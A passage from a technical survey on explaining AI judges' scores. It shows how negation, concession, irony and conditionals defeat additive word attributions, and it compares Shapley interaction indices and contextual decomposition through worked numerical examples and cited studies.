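The difference may come partly from the prompts. Paris is a correct answer for every country but France, so a model can give the same answer almost every time. No such default answer works for both "not a gas" and "not in Asia". The two studies also examined mostly different models. A smaller study, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), also points to the middle layers. It traced negation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6, although disabling these heads had the opposite effect on an outside dataset.

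Both of the larger studies found something that looks additive inside the model. In Yoon and colleagues' study, negation shifted the internal state at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction across questions, and subtracting that shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. But a constant shift inside the network does not produce a constant change in its output, because later layers combine it with everything else. Zhou and colleagues contrast "not", which supports no answer by itself, with the words in ordinary factual recall, where "Colosseum" and "country" each independently support the answer "Italy".

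### Concession

A concession sets up an expectation and then denies it. In an example from *Two-Part Discourse Markers in Chinese*, a puppy hears a bell that would normally make her bark, but she stays calm. In a review, "Although the acting is wooden, the story is gripping" leads readers to expect a bad verdict and then gives a fairly good one. "Although the story is gripping, the acting is wooden" makes the same two claims but reads as a negative review. The main clause carries more weight, so a judge has to consider both clauses together with "although", which marks the one the writer is conceding.

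Let A be the conceded clause about the acting, including "although", and B the main clause about the story. Suppose a judge gives these scores:

v(∅) = 0, v(A) = −1, v(B) = 1 and v(A and B) = 0.8

A lowers the score by 1 if it is added first, and from 1 to 0.8 if it is added after B. Its Shapley value is therefore (−1 − 0.2)/2 = −0.6, and B's is the remaining 1.4. The judge correctly gives the complaint little weight in the full sentence, but a writer who relied on A's Shapley value would expect deleting the complaint to raise the score by 0.6, when it would raise it by only 0.2. B's value is also higher than the score of 1 that B produces by itself, because it includes half of the effect of the concession.

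The structure is clearer when "although" counts as a separate part. Suppose the two clauses together score 0 without it, and "although" changes nothing unless both clauses are present. Then no pair of parts has a pure interaction, and the whole effect of 0.8 comes from the three parts together. The Shapley value credits each part with a third of this effect, so "although" gets 0.27, the complaint −0.73 and the praise 1.27. Deleting "although" would lower the score by 0.8, three times its Shapley value.

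A judge that overlooked "although" would score the full sentence at 0, and shares of −1 and 1 would describe it exactly. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this can happen, at least in small models. It uses invented nouns so that models cannot rely on world knowledge. A reader can infer from "Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer feps to geks" that feps are leafy vegetables. If "because" replaced "even though", the reader would infer that they are not.

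All 17 open models (up to 14 billion parameters), including one trained to reason before answering, performed at chance on concessions, but most were above chance on causal connectives. When "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, accuracy often fell below chance. The questions had only two possible answers, so in those cases the models mostly gave the answer that would be right for "because". The frequency of a connective in web text did not explain the results. Familiar nouns, as in a sentence about preferring mangoes to kale, helped the larger models considerably, but they helped least on concessions.

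The test measures what a model can infer about an unknown object, which is harder than weighing a complaint against a compliment, so a judge could fail it and still score the film review sensibly. Brubaker and colleagues also did not test large commercial models. People find concessions difficult too. In experiments cited in *Implicit Causality and Pronoun Resolution in Intersubjective Discourse Relations*, they read concessive sentences more slowly than causal ones and remembered them less well.

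### Irony

In irony, a speaker says one thing and means something close to the opposite, and the listener has to notice the mismatch. *Sarcasm-R1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post in which someone says they may have sprained an ankle and adds that Tuesday "has been going so swimmingly". The second sentence is cheerful by itself and becomes a complaint only when read with the first, by someone who knows that a sprained ankle spoils a day.

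Suppose the sentence of praise scores 1 alone, the sentence about the injury scores −0.5 alone, and the two together score −1.5. The praise raises the score by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0. The injury sentence gets the full −1.5. A reader of these values would conclude that the author complained about an ankle and added something neutral, but the praise is ironic and lowers the score by 1 when the injury sentence is present.

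The result depends on what counts as a part. If the injury is instead fixed background that is always in the judge's input, the starting value is −0.5 and the praise gets −1, which is its real effect in this situation. If the injury is missing from the input, the judge wrongly scores the post at 1. No attribution method could reveal the missing cue, since masking can only test parts that are in the input.

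Online, the cues to a comment's meaning often lie outside its text. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a benchmark of indirect and playful Chinese comments, treats the whole exchange as the unit of interpretation. Its tests remove the original post, the comment being answered or the surrounding replies to find which of these provide evidence for a reading. A reward model that sees only a prompt and an answer may lack such evidence.

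Praise probably scores well by itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, and positive words received higher rewards than negative ones. In eight of ten reward models, the reward also rose faster with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. The result does not indicate a fault, since the prompt invites praise, but irony uses these same positive words.

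Yang and colleagues tested general models on five sarcasm datasets. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which are now old models, scored between 69.0% and 84.5%, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, GPT-4o scored 76.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.7%, but only about 22% of its texts are sarcastic, so a model that always answered "not sarcastic" would score around 78% on a sample with the same mix. *RAM-SD* (2026) summarizes wider evaluations and reports that language models lead the field in sarcasm detection but remain sensitive to the wording of the prompt and have trouble with cultural nuance.

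The researchers also trained their own model, with separate rewards for its reasoning about language, context and emotion. Its accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 87.3%. Removing the reward for emotional reasoning, which mostly concerned contrasts such as a cheerful phrase about a painful event, lowered average accuracy by 4.9 points. Removing the reward for language lowered it by 3.8 points, and removing the one for context lowered it by 2.5.

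### Phrases whose sentiment departs from their parts

Irony is one of several things that can make a phrase more positive or negative than its parts suggest. Dankers and Lucas (2023), in *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, measured this gap for 259 phrases from film reviews, each made up of two shorter phrases. They replaced one half with three alternatives of the same grammatical type and similar sentiment, and asked people to rate all the versions on a seven-point scale. They then subtracted the average rating of the altered versions from the rating of the original. They did the same for the other half and kept the larger gap.

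For 67 of the 259 phrases, the gap was more than one point in either direction. Figurative phrases were over-represented among the largest gaps, and phrases that joined a positive half to a negative one tended to have larger gaps than phrases whose halves agreed. The table shows four of the most extreme cases. Its last column shows predictions from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained on other phrases from the same reviews. Ratings run from 0 (most negative) to 6 (most positive).

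| Phrase | People's rating | Gap | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the franchise's best years are long past" | 0.33 | −4.11 | 1.00 |
| "a pressure cooker of horrified awe" | 1.00 | −2.56 | 3.67 |
| "all the excitement of eating oatmeal" | 2.00 | −3.00 | 2.33 |
| "a nearly terminal case of the cutes" | 5.33 | 4.11 | 2.00 |

The model wrongly scored "a nearly terminal case of the cutes" as mildly negative, perhaps because of "terminal", and explaining the score cannot correct that error. It scored the oatmeal phrase almost as people did, but the attribution for that phrase could mislead because it has to give "excitement" a number, even though the word is what makes the phrase an insult.

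Eight sentiment models, all related to RoBERTa, did worse on the 67 phrases with large gaps than on the full set of 259. Their F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy out of 1, ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 on the 67 phrases and from 0.40 to 0.49 on the full set. The study does not show how often such phrases occur in ordinary text, because Dankers and Lucas chose phrases that earlier raters had agreed on and that they could find suitable replacements for.

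The other 192 phrases may be compositional without being additive. The researchers compare the sentiment of each phrase with the sentiment people usually give to phrases whose halves have the same sentiments. If one kind of opening reliably reversed whatever followed it, the gap between the two would be zero, even though the interaction between the halves would be large. The researchers acknowledge that a rich enough description of the parts would make every phrase compositional.

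### Conditionals

A speaker who says "if p, then q" asserts neither p nor q, only a connection between them. In classical logic, the sentence is false only when p is true and q is false. This matters most to a judge of factual accuracy. Take the sentence "If the air pressure is a third of normal, water boils at about 70 °C". It is true, but the claim that water boils at about 70 °C is false without the condition. Suppose a judge gives 1 for a true statement, −1 for a false one and 0 for text that makes no claim:

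v(condition) = 0, v(claim) = −1 and v(condition and claim) = 1

The condition adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. The claim adds −1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. All the accuracy is therefore credited to the condition, which states nothing, and none to the claim about boiling water, even though the judge made no mistake. Masking single words is worse, because removing only "if" leaves a false statement about the air pressure.

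Some conditionals, which linguists call biscuit conditionals, work differently. Someone who says "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" is claiming that there is pizza whether or not anyone is hungry. If the oven is empty, an accurate judge should score the sentence at −1 with or without the condition. The shares are then correctly 0 for the condition and −1 for the claim. Both kinds of conditional have the form "if p, q", so the grammar alone does not show whether additive credit will be correct.

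A third reading lies between these two. People usually take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean that they will get no money unless they mow it. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared how 313 people and 25 models interpret conditional sentences in English, Catalan, Italian and Spanish. In the critical items, the condition was false. Readers learned that the lawn had not been mowed and had to decide whether Paul got his €50, or learned that John was not hungry and had to decide whether there was pizza.

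When the condition was false, people answered in more than 88% of cases that Paul had not been paid, and in 57% that there was pizza. Most models applied the same rule to both kinds of conditional. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the logical definition, under which a false condition doesn't determine whether the rest of the sentence is true. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 and Grok 4 Fast, always read "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 therefore gave the expected answer on 97.2% of the lawn-type items but 16.7% of the pizza-type ones. When the condition was true, models and people did equally well. Neither the type of model nor its openness predicted the results.

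The researchers count the strictly logical answer as an error. That is debatable for a judge of accuracy, because it is logically sound not to conclude that Paul got nothing, and only a little over half of the people gave the expected answer about the pizza. The tests also date from October and November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a judge that treats every conditional alike will misread some of them, and the attribution will reproduce the mistake.

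People also expect the condition to be relevant to the outcome, which depends on both clauses together. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) contrasts "If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off" with "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The second sentence may well be true, but it sounds odd because socks have no bearing on televisions. Language models' judgments of such sentences depended on both probability and relevance, to a degree that varied with the model and the prompt.

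Hedges weaken a claim without giving a condition. Following the linguist Bruce Fraser, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats expressions such as "probably" and "I think" as signals of how strongly a speaker is committed to a statement. It also cites evidence that the hedges in models' own answers do not reliably match their internal confidence. A judge that rewards hedging may therefore reward words that are a poor guide to how reliable the answer is. In the ratings by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, modal expressions such as "might" and "would be" acted like a weaker form of negation, lowering the ratings of positive words by 0.317 on average and raising those of negative words by 0.238.

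Some factuality judges extract separate claims from a text, check each one and combine the results, so a conditional can lose its condition before any claim's share of the score is computed. The instructions in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) guard against this by requiring that a claim mean the same in isolation as in its original context. "Water boils at about 70 °C" fails that test when its condition is missing. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifying details attached to the basic fact they modify, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that checking hypotheticals as if they were factual claims can penalise a model unfairly. A judge that drops the condition marks a true sentence as false, and the per-claim scores attribute the lost points to the statement about boiling water. This attribution accurately describes how the judge went wrong, but anyone who uses it to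 revise the text will change a correct sentence.

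## Shapley interaction indices

An interaction index assigns a number to groups of parts as well as to single parts, so "not good" can have its own value in addition to those of "not" and "good". Pure interactions already provide such values, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ of them, and each describes a group with every other word masked. Most interaction indices cover only groups of up to k words, where k is the order of the explanation, and average over the words that may surround a group. An explanation of order two has one number for each word and one for each pair.

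### Second differences

The indices all start from the discrete second difference of two parts i and j:

Δ(ij | T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

This is the interaction in Chang and colleagues' version of the Shapley formula, where T is again any set of parts that contains neither i nor j.

"Not good" has no other words, so T is empty and the second difference is −1.8, as before. In longer texts, the second difference depends on T. "Although the acting is wooden, the story is gripping" can again be split into three parts, "although", the complaint and the praise. The complaint scores −1 and the praise 1, and the two together score 0 without "although" and 0.8 with it. The second difference of complaint and praise is therefore 0 when "although" is masked and 0.8 when it is present.

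That change, from 0 to 0.8, is the third difference of the three parts. The general formula for a group S sums over every subset L of S:

Δ(S | T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T with L)

When T is empty, this is the pure interaction d(S). In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal point out that the third difference is the same whichever of the three parts is added last. They also warn that a zero means only that the parts do not all interact at once, and that some pairs among them may still interact.

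A negative interaction value can reflect either redundancy or reversal. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for computing these indices, describes positive values as synergy and negative ones as redundancy. That description fits the toy review from earlier, where "nice" scores 0.7, "good" scores 0.6 and both together score 0.7, so their second difference is −0.6. The value for "not good" is also negative, but there "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

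### The Shapley interaction index

Guillermo Owen proposed averaging the second difference of a pair over all sets T, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered the idea twenty years later. Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups, and he and Marc Roubens then supplied the axioms. The Shapley interaction index of a group S is

SII(S) = Σ (|T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!) × Δ(S | T)

where the sum runs over every set T of parts outside S. The weights come from a random order, as they do for the Shapley value. Glue the parts of S together so that they count as one part, unmask everything in a random order, and let T be whatever comes before the glued part. The index is the average of Δ(S | T) over all such orders.

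For a single part, the index is the ordinary Shapley value. Grabisch and Roubens showed that it is the only index that has this property and also satisfies linearity, symmetry, a dummy condition (a part that never interacts has an index of zero in every group) and a recursive condition. For pairs, the recursive condition requires the index of i and j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. Fujimoto and colleagues found the recursive condition technical and tailor-made, and replaced it with one that is easier to interpret. Under their condition, if the members of a group have no effect until all of them are present, the group's index should be the Shapley value it would have as a single part.

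The index measures how strongly a group of parts interacts on average, and it does not divide up the score. The Shapley values of the single parts already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so adding the interaction indices of the pairs usually gives a different total. In "not good", the two words have Shapley values of 0.1 and −1.1, and the pair has an interaction index of −1.8. These sum to −2.8, although the phrase scores −1.

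Averaging can also hide an interaction. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, consider a majority function, which could be a judge that accepts an essay if it contains at least two of three arguments. When the third argument is missing, the essay needs both of the others, and their second difference is 1. When the third is present, either of the others is enough, and their second difference is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair, and gives −2 to the three arguments together. The same kind of cancellation made "good" look unimportant in "not good", but here it affects the pairs.

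### Three indices that sum to the score

Three newer indices keep linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition, and also require the values of all groups up to size k to sum to v(N) − v(∅). For single parts, only the Shapley value satisfies all four conditions. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that many rules satisfy them for groups, so each index needs something more to define it uniquely.

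**n-Shapley values.** Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of the largest size and correct the values of smaller groups until the total is right. At order two, the correction takes half of each pair's value away from each of its members:

Φ(ij) = SII(ij)

Φ(i) = φᵢ − ½ × Σ SII(ij), summed over every other part j

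For higher orders, they build the values up one order at a time. The value of a smaller group S at order k is

Φₖ(S) = Φₖ₋₁(S) + B(k − |S|) × Σ SII(S with K)

where K runs over every group of k − |S| other parts, and B(1), B(2), B(3) and B(4) are the Bernoulli numbers −1/2, 1/6, 0 and −1/30. (The n in the name of the method is the order, not the number of parts.) The purpose is to have a series of explanations that starts with the Shapley values at order one and ends with the pure interactions when the order equals the number of parts.

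The shapiq package calls these values k-SII. Its documentation page *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* applies them to a small classifier and the sentence "I really loved this amazing film". The estimated Shapley values are 0.156 for "amazing", 0.147 for "loved" and 0.137 for "really". They do not show whether "really" raises the classifier's score on its own or by strengthening "loved". The page then computes values for pairs of words, which can distinguish these two effects.

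**The Shapley–Taylor index.** Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted the values of small groups to stay free of larger interactions. Their extra condition, interaction distribution, concerns a judge whose score depends only on whether all of some group T is present. No smaller group inside T may receive any of that score, unless it has the maximum size k. The index that follows is

STI(S) = d(S) if S has fewer than k parts

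STI(S) = (k/n) × Σ Δ(S | T) / C(n − 1, |T|) if S has exactly k parts

At order two, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each part its score alone minus v(∅) and gives the pairs everything else. The index is named after the Taylor series. Suppose each part stays in the text with probability x. The expected score then goes from v(∅) at x = 0 to v(N) at x = 1. Expanding it around x = 0 gives the pure interactions of single parts, then those of pairs, and so on. The index of order k assigns the remainder of the series to groups of size k.

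Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on a neural network trained on film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation appeared as a positive pair interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in the score.

**Faith-Shap.** Tsai and colleagues started from the fact that the Shapley values are the best weighted additive fit to the judge's scores. They allow the fitted model to have terms for groups of up to k parts, and choose the values E that minimise

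Σ μ(S) × (v(S) − Σ E(T))²

The inner sum runs over every group T inside S with at most k parts, including the empty group. The weights μ(S) are the KernelSHAP weights, so the fit must again be exact for the empty text and the full text. Tsai and colleagues proved that this is the only index from such a weighted fit that satisfies the four conditions. It is designed to predict the scores of masked versions as well as a model of limited order can.

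Nobody needs to run the regression to find the exact values, because they have a closed form in terms of pure interactions:

E(S) = d(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × (|S| / (k + |S|)) × C(k, |S|) × Σ w(T) × d(T)

w(T) = C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|)

The sum covers every group T that contains S and has more than k parts. The first term is the pure interaction of S, and the sum is S's share of the interactions that are too large to have their own terms.

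At order two, all three indices give "not good" the values 1 for "good", −0.2 for "not" and −1.8 for the pair. They agree because, with only two words, there is no larger interaction to redistribute. More generally, Bordt and von Luxburg show that the three indices match one another and the pure interactions whenever no interaction in the model involves more than k parts. The order-two values for "not good" also distinguish the judge from its additive twin, which the Shapley values could not.

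### A text that scores only when it is complete

The indices differ when an interaction involves more parts than the order of the explanation allows. Suppose a judge gives 1 to a three-step proof and 0 to any version with a step missing. The only pure interaction is among all three steps, and an explanation of order two has no term for it.

| Index at order two | Each step | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
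| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second difference of two steps is 0 without the third step and 1 with it, so a pair's value is the weight the index gives to the case where the third step is present. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single unit, so the third step comes before the pair in half of all orders. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the two steps separate and counts only the orders in which the third step comes before both, which are a third of all orders.

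Under Shapley–Taylor, the pairs therefore total 1 and the single steps get 0. Under n-Shapley values, the pairs total 3/2, and each of the three single steps gets −1/6, which brings the overall total back to 1.

Faith-Shap gets the same numbers by prediction. By symmetry, every step has the same value a and every pair the same value b. The fit must give 1 for the full proof, so 3a + 3b = 1. It then predicts a for one step and 2a + b, which equals a + 1/3, for two steps. The true score is 0 in both cases and the weights are equal, so the squared error is smallest when the two predictions are equally far from zero. This gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2, so the fit predicts −1/6 for one step and 1/6 for two. The Shapley–Taylor values correctly predict 0 for one step but predict 1/3 for two. Their sum of squared errors is 1/3, twice that of Faith-Shap.

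n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap match partly because there happen to be three parts. For a proof with four necessary steps, n-Shapley values give 1/3 to each pair and −1/4 to each step, Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5, and Shapley–Taylor gives 1/6 and 0. n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap stay close because, as Muschalik and colleagues note, n-Shapley values of order two also solve a weighted fit, with weights slightly different from Faith-Shap's.

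Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar example to argue against corrected Shapley interaction values. Their function is the sum of three features plus c times the product of all three, and they expect each feature to get a main effect of 1. They print the corrected main effect as 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6. The main effect therefore turns negative when c exceeds 6, not 3, but their objection to the negative sign still stands.

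### Negative shares for parts that never hurt

Adding a step to the proof never lowers the judge's score, and removing one from the full proof lowers it from 1 to 0. Yet someone who sees −1/6 next to a step might think that the judge would prefer the proof without it. One of the axioms in Fujimoto and colleagues' paper requires that no single part have a negative value if adding parts can never lower the total. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom, but n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap can violate it at order two.

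The negative sign appears only because the pairs are assigned an interaction that belongs to all three steps. Redundancy does not cause it, since every second difference in the proof example is 0 or 1. This makes the example what Chang and colleagues call a convex game, the kind for which they consider the Shapley value a reasonable division.

At order two, a single part's value can be interpreted only together with the values of the pairs that contain it. Adding half of each pair's value to each of its members turns the step's value of −1/6 into −1/6 + ½ × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3, which is its Shapley value. This works for any text and for all three indices that sum to the score, because the combined shares satisfy the four Shapley axioms and only the Shapley values do. Bordt and von Luxburg use this principle in their charts, where each feature has one bar that stacks its own value and its portions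 of the larger groups' values.

The same thing happens in the sentence about the wooden acting. At order two, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap both assign −0.13 to "although" and 0.4 to each of the three pairs. A writer who deleted "although" because of its negative value would lower the score by 0.8 points.

A negative value can also be real, like the −0.2 for "not". The score of the part alone and the score of the text without it help to tell the cases apart. If the part alone scores no worse than v(∅) and removing it does not improve the text's score, the negative value gives no reason to cut the part, though the part might still hurt in some other combination. Another test is to raise the order. At order three, every index that sums to the score gives 0 to each step and each pair, and 1 to the three steps together.

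Shapley–Taylor avoids the negative shares, but Tsai and colleagues argue that it distorts the values too much in doing so. They consider 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of two or more earns 1 for each member, minus 0.1 for each pair, since people sometimes fail to cooperate. One would expect individual values near 1 and pair values near −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because a person alone earns nothing, so it has to give each pair 0.1 to reach the right total. This makes cooperation look helpful when it mostly does slight harm.

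n-Shapley values fall in between, with 0.5 for each person and 0 for each pair. The second difference of a pair is 1.9 when nobody else is there, −1.1 when one other person is there, and −0.1 with any larger group. The indices disagree because they give the first, unusual case different weights: 18% in Shapley–Taylor, 10% in n-Shapley values and under 5% in Faith-Shap.

The example suits Faith-Shap, but Shapley–Taylor is better for measuring what a word contributes by itself, because its values for single words are exact. Faith-Shap predicts that one person working alone would earn 0.95, when the true figure is 0. Faith-Shap is the better choice for predicting how the judge would score many different shortened versions.

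### "Completely blown away"

Tsai and colleagues also compared the indices on real text. Their judge was BERT, an earlier language model, trained to output the probability that a film review is positive. It gave 0.994 to the review "I still remember watching Satya for the first time. I was completely blown away". They masked words by deleting them and estimated the pair values at order two. The table shows some of these values. If a pair is not in an index's list of the 15 largest, the table gives the upper limit that the list implies for its size.

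| Pair | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blown" and "away" | 0.293 | 0.345 | 0.318 |
| "completely" and "blown" | 0.063 | at most 0.107 | 0.126 |
| "completely" and "away" | −0.101 | −0.107 | at most 0.074 |
| "remember" and "blown" | −0.158 | −0.110 | −0.180 |
| "the" and "first" | at most 0.049 | 0.191 | 0.144 |

The paper's main text gives 0.283 for the first Faith-Shap value. The last column also applies to n-Shapley values, because they have the same pair values at order two.

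All three indices rank "blown" and "away" as the strongest pair. This makes sense, because neither word conveys much about a film without the other. The results for "completely" are less consistent. Its interaction with "blown" is positive in two of the lists, and its interaction with "away" is negative in two. To a reader, "completely" strengthens the whole phrase "blown away". An order-two explanation has no term for three words, so it spreads any three-word effect over pairs and single words, which may explain the mixed signs. The study did not compute an order-three explanation, which would have tested this.

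Some of the disagreement may come from estimation. The sentence has 14 words, so it has 16,384 masked versions, and the researchers used about 4,000 of them. For Faith-Shap they ran a regression with a penalty that pushes small values towards zero, which could explain why "the" and "first" do not appear in its list. They estimated the Shapley–Taylor values by averaging over random orders, without such a penalty.

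Another review contains the words "Never forgot this movie". Faith-Shap gives "never" −0.163 and "forgot" −0.254, but the pair 0.818, so its values show two unfavourable words that become praise in combination. Shapley–Taylor gives the pair 1.077, and the Shapley interaction index gives it 1.166. These values can exceed 1 even though the judge outputs a probability, because a second difference, which adds two probabilities and subtracts two others, can be as high as 2.

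Tsai and colleagues conclude that the indices find similar pairs and that only Faith-Shap also gives useful values for single words. They dismiss the Shapley–Taylor values of single words as trivial because each is the judge's score for a one-word review minus its score for an empty one. For negation, however, this difference is the stable value of "good" that the Shapley value obscured. The evidence is also limited to five reviews, which the researchers chose because they found the interactions interesting.

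### Choosing the order

A higher order leaves less to redistribute, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable:

| Words | Order one | Order two | Order three | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 10³⁰ |

Muschalik and colleagues describe the choice of order as a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. The Shapley values are the simplest explanation, while the complete set of pure interactions reproduces every score exactly. They consider the original Shapley interaction index unsuitable for interpretation because it assigns a value to every possible group.

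Exact computation takes the same number of calls to the judge at every order, because even order one needs the value of every coalition. Estimates need fewer calls. On film reviews of 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 calls to bring the average squared error of the pair values below 0.001 for Faith-Shap, compared with 2,781 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. *TT-FSI* (2026) aims to compute Faith-Shap at a larger scale, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) derives formulas for both Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor when decision trees stand in for the original model.

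High-order interactions are also harder to estimate when the coalition values are noisy, for example because the method fills masked positions with random samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose only interaction involves a known number of features. With enough samples, they could estimate an interaction among three features precisely. They could detect an interaction among seven features but not measure it well, and using too few samples produced false effects in smaller groups of features. A judge that always gives the same score to the same masked text does not have this problem.

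One way to choose the order is to raise it until the values stop changing, because n-Shapley values of a higher order differ from those of a lower one only if the judge has interactions of that size. Comparing Faith-Shap with Shapley–Taylor is another useful check, since a clear difference between them means the order is too low. Agreement between Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values is weaker evidence that the order is high enough. In the three-step proof, for example, a second judge that scores single steps at −1/6, two steps at 1/6 and the full proof at 1 would have the same values as the first judge under both indices, although it has no three-way interaction.

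A judge with large interactions may still be easy to describe. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the most similar known examples. They point out that one can explain such a classifier by showing those examples. Likewise, "accepts the proof only if all the steps are there" explains the proof judge better than any table of pair values.

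Whether people can use the tables is less clear. Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, warn that people who use explanations without fully understanding them often reach false conclusions. Their tool for tabular data adds one feature at a time and plots how each addition changes the prediction. Their study with machine-learning experts tested these plots, not how well people read Shapley interaction indices. Someone reading Faith-Shap values has to know, for instance, that a negative value for a single word may be harmless.

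Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, shorten the explanation by dividing the features into non-overlapping groups whose members interact strongly, and giving one number to each group. In "The plot is not clever but the acting is good", "not clever" could form one group and "good" another. The explanation would then be additive again, but over groups instead of single words. The method balances how well the groups represent the model against the length of the explanation. There are too many possible groupings to try them all, so it uses a statistical test to discard unpromising ones. In their experiments, the explanations were more accurate than Shapley values and easier to interpret than n-Shapley values. However, a word can belong to only one group, so the method can treat either "completely blown away" or "blown away" as a unit, but cannot show that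 the second is part of the first.

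## Phrase, tree and gradient methods, and whether they recover linguistic structure

Interaction indices treat every combination of words alike and need the judge's score on many masked versions of a text. Other methods follow a phrase through the network's calculations, take second derivatives, or score only the groups of words that form a tree. Most of this work appeared between 2018 and 2021 and explains sentiment classifiers and early language models far weaker than today's judges. The results for those models are now of historical interest, but the methods have the same strengths and weaknesses when applied to today's judges.

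### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, set out to measure what a phrase contributes within a particular review. They designed their method, contextual decomposition, for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common kind of language network before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each word. The final state determines the score. Contextual decomposition splits the state h into two parts:

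h = β + γ

Here β comes from the chosen phrase alone, and γ is everything that involves at least one word outside it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before the first word, set β and γ to zero.
2. At each word, the network adds up several terms (the new word, the old β, the old γ and a constant) and passes the sum through a squashing function such as tanh. The squashed sum is not the sum of the squashed terms, so the method gives each term its Shapley value. If β and γ are the only terms, the share of β is ½ × [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ × [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)].
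3. The network multiplies some of these results together. Multiplying two sums gives a product for each pair of terms. A product goes to β if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and a constant, and otherwise to γ.
4. After the last word, apply the weights of the output layer to β. The result is the phrase's score.

As an invented example, suppose that in step 3 the phrase supplies 0.5 of one factor and 0.6 of the other, while the rest of the text supplies 0.2 and −1. The product is 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28, of which β gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and γ gets the remaining −0.58. The interaction between the phrase and the rest of the text goes entirely to γ at this step, whereas the Shapley value would give the phrase half. This resembles the uneven division of "not good" in which "good" keeps its score of 1.

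In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four comparison methods, including leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients, gave "favorite" a neutral or highly negative score.

The negation test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews with sentiment labels for every phrase as well as every review. Murdoch and colleagues searched it for phrases of fewer than ten words in which a negation such as "not" or "lacks" comes before something positive or negative. For each phrase they computed

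interaction = score of the whole phrase − score of the negation − score of the negated part

This is the calculation that gave −1.8 for "not good", with phrase scores in place of coalition values. The interactions for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting", and both kinds lay at the outer edges of the range for short phrases in general. Leave-one-out was the only competing method that could produce such interactions, and its values for the two kinds overlapped around zero. The evidence is a plot of the distributions, without an error rate, but it indicates that this LSTM treated the two kinds of negation differently. A model that only added up word weights would have shown no interaction.

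Another test used reviews in which a long phrase has the opposite sentiment to the whole review. The researchers measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradients 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. The test favours contextual decomposition because it counts a score as right when the score matches the sentiment of the phrase by itself. A favourable phrase can lower the score of the text around it, as "good" does after "not", and a method that gives such a phrase a negative score is correctly measuring its effect on that text rather than its sentiment by itself.

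### Averaging over sampled contexts

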